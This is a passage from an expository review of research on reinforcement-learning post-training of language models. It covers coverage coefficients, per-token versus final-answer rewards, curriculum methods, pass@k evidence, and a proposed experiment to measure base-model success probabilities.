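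*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that some set of weights ranks each correct token above the alternatives by a margin, provided everything before it is correct. If the learner gets a reward only for a completely correct answer, it may need exponentially many reward queries to master problems on which the base model does no better than random guessing. More pretraining does not remove this obstacle in general, because in the worst case, enough labelled examples to make the model better than guessing on all but a fraction ε of problems are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, to reduce its error to about ε without any reinforcement learning.

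If the learner can check each token as it goes, the worst-case number of queries no longer grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With k possible tokens and an answer of length N, it falls from about kᴺ to about Nk, ignoring other factors. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a simulation with answers of 128 tokens and 32 choices for each token, where kᴺ is about 10¹⁹³ and Nk is 4,096. For four of the 32 kinds of problem, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹². Training with a reward for the final answer left all four probabilities near zero, while training with checks on every token raised their average.

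Checking every step of the 200-step answer would cut the search to about 220 attempted steps, but each check has to establish that the answer is still on the right path. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion. An agent running a business would need someone to tell it, before the result was known, whether its fortieth decision was right.

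### Building up from shorter problems

Training can also create coverage. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) choose the model's next practice problems based on its failures. Without this selection, the computation required grows as the coverage coefficient divided by the permitted error rate. Selecting problems this way confines the coefficient to an initial amount of computation that barely depends on the error rate. For an error rate of 1% and a coefficient of 1.4 billion, the coefficient's contribution falls from about 140 billion to roughly 1.4 billion, which is still very large.

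The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), greatly reduces this coefficient for computations in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input, like keeping a running total. Its algorithm learns to solve short blocks, improves its accuracy on them by combining several models, and chains the blocks together. The base model then has to cover only a block, not the full length. If the 200 steps split into ten blocks of 20, the base model completes a block about 12% of the time, so the coefficient is about 8 instead of 1.4 billion.

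This works because any stretch of such a computation is a smaller problem of the same kind. The theorem also requires deterministic steps, a verifier that can judge the state at the end of each block, and a base model that can handle every block from every possible starting state. A long software project may split up this way, but an unexpected failure halfway through can leave the agent in a state unlike any the base model handles well.

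### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a 2025 study, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but that the base model catches up when both get many attempts. This suggests that training mainly makes answers the base model could already produce more frequent.

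Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in five language models on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to the training method, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem and favors those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With groups of 16, only about one group in 90 million would contain a correct attempt at the 200-step answer.

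Cai and colleagues then added worked solutions from a stronger model for 20 problems at the edge of the trainee's ability. These solutions supplied the missing coverage, and further reinforcement learning made it reliable. After three of these cycles, pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models.

Other experiments show expansion without a teacher. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by known rules, which let them check every step. On the two hardest groups of test problems, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, because the ordinary solution was too long for the space allowed. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid shortcut, such as turning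 "bae" into "a" in one step instead of two. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits.

This doesn't contradict the coverage bound, whose proof uses a single prompt, with no easier problems to practice on. In the rewriting task, 60% of the training problems had ordinary solutions that fit, and the shortcuts the model learned during training carried over to longer problems.

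Agents that use tools have shown gains too. *KARL* (2026) reports on a knowledge agent built from GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen, and it began to solve some training problems that the base model had failed every time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of tool interactions. It finds that training expands what agents can do when a task requires combining several tool uses, and that most of the improvement is in reasoning rather than retrieving information.

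Sixteen failures are only weak evidence of poor coverage, however. A model that succeeds on 17% of attempts will fail sixteen times in a row about once in twenty. Even 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.3%, and a training run can sample far more than 1,024 attempts. These studies establish that training makes new problems solvable within a practical number of attempts, but not that it found answers the base model had almost no chance of producing.

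*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes whether a base model has the individual skills a solution requires from whether it has any real chance of producing the complete solution. In synthetic tasks with three small language models, some versions could carry out every skill reliably but still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the skills was enough to make reinforcement learning work. The result favors the view that prior knowledge moves the difficulty, since models that had every skill still had to search for a complete solution.

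Related evidence comes from ordinary mathematics problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a base model's pass@k generally predicts its pass@k after training. It also finds that reinforcement learning applied directly to an unfinished base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas the improvement was narrower when the model was first trained on worked solutions. Some apparent gains may simply reflect a model learning to finish with an answer in the required format. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), one base model often failed to do this, and problems where it failed more often tended to show larger gains.

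### Why success does not supply the guarantee

Agents succeed at many tasks for which no theorem predicts success, which is good evidence that those tasks are not the worst case. If each task had an arbitrary hidden answer, as in the lower-bound constructions, training would have made no progress.

A guarantee also requires someone to state the property that makes the tasks easy, prove that it is sufficient, and verify that the next task has it. Whole-answer coverage, per-token coverage with suitable features, and division into shorter blocks are candidates for a property that can be stated and proved sufficient. Nobody has verified any of them for an agent in an open-ended environment.

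Benchmarks alone can't show that a model's coverage coefficient is small, because the coefficient is a maximum over all prompts and a benchmark score is an average. A model with an excellent average score may still give the right response almost no probability on the one prompt where a wrong action starts a fire. A test of average prediction error can miss a rare state for the same reason.

### A measurement that would settle more

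Sampling is a poor way to measure tiny probabilities, but researchers can often calculate them directly. When a correct solution is known, they can feed it to the base model and multiply the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens. If a task has only one correct answer, the product is the exact chance of success, even when that chance is one in a trillion.

The experiment would use families of such tasks at several lengths. As Qu proposes, the researchers would fix their measurements and predictions before training starts. They would then train a separate copy of the base model on each length, with rewards for final answers only, and count the attempts it needs to solve new problems of that length reliably. If the base model gets each step right with probability 0.9, the two kinds of coverage predict very different growth:

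| Steps | Average attempts per success before training | Per-token coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 190 | about 1.11 |
| 100 | about 38,000 | about 1.11 |
| 200 | about 1.4 billion | about 1.11 |

If the number of training attempts grows as in the second column, whole-answer coverage is the limit for that family. If it grows only in proportion to the length, or to a small power of the length, the model is using structure within the answers. A second set of runs that mixes in shorter problems would show how much of the progress comes from building up from those to longer ones.

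The measurement is harder for most work that people want agents to do, because a program or a research report has many acceptable versions. The probability of one known solution therefore gives only a lower limit on the chance of success. Researchers could raise this limit by adding the probabilities of many other solutions, but they would not know how many they had missed.
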